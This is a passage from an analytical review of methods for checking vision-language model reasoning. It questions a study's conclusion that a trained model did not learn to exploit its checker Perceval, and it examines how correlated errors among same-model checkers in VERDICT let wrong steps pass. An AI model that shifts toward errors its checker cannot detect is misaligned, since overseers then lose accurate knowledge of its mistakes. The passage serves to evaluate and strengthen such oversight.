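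Min and colleagues checked whether the model was learning to exploit Perceval's weaknesses. The share of responses that Perceval flagged fell at first and then leveled off. They argue that it would have kept falling if the model had been exploiting those weaknesses, and conclude that no significant exploitation took place.

This doesn't follow, because the curve shows only the errors that Perceval flags. Suppose 40% of responses contain a false claim before training, and Perceval flags 30% and misses 10%. After training, the flagged share levels off at 20%. The same curve could result from two different outcomes. If Perceval still misses 10%, the true share has fallen to 30%. If Perceval now misses 20% because the model has shifted to false claims it can't detect, the true share is still 40%.

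Because the penalty is mild, the model gains little from avoiding a flag, which makes exploitation that looks deliberate less likely. The better final answers also suggest that the model learned more than how to hide its errors. But only human labels could show how many false claims remain, as with the corrections that the Claude models checked.

### Agreement among several checkers

Several checkers might be more reliable than one if they make different mistakes. In August 2026, Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *VERDICT*. Their solver proposes three versions of each step, and three checkers score every version from 0 to 1. One checks whether the step matches the image, another whether it follows logically, and the third whether it is relevant to the question.

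A formula moves the three scores toward each other, changing the visual checker's score least. The method accepts a step if the average is above 0.6 and the remaining disagreement is below 0.1. It then continues with the accepted version with the highest average. For example, scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 pass, but 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 don't, although both sets initially average 0.7.

Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, from an average of 66.3% to 70.2%. Choosing the version with the highest plain average of the three scores gave 68.7%, so accounting for disagreement added about 1.5 points. Disagreement was only a moderate sign of error. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect chain, the incorrect chain has more disagreement about 65% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

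For perception steps, the three checkers don't really provide three independent checks, because only the visual checker compares the step with the chart. Suppose a step misreads the chart and states, "The May bar stands at 40." The statement is relevant to the question and contradicts no earlier step, so the logic and relevance checkers have no grounds to reject it. If the visual checker misses the error, all three approve the step and it passes.

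The checkers are also all the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with different prompts, and so is the solver. If the model can't make out the top of a bar, a different prompt may not help. Suppose three visual checkers each miss 30% of the wrong readings. All three would miss only 2.7% if their errors were independent, but still 30% if they always missed the same ones.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when all the checkers are confidently wrong, and they leave measuring how often this happens to future work. When they used the same solver with smaller versions of the checkers, with 2 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, accuracy on a spatial reasoning test fell to 0.4 points below that of the solver alone. Comparing the smaller checkers' scores evidently didn't make up for their weaker judgment.

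Researchers could use datasets such as MiCEval to test directly whether different models make errors independently. They could ask several models whether each false description matches its image, and count how many false descriptions all of them accept. If that count is much higher than expected from their individual miss rates, the models' agreement is only weak evidence that a claim is true.
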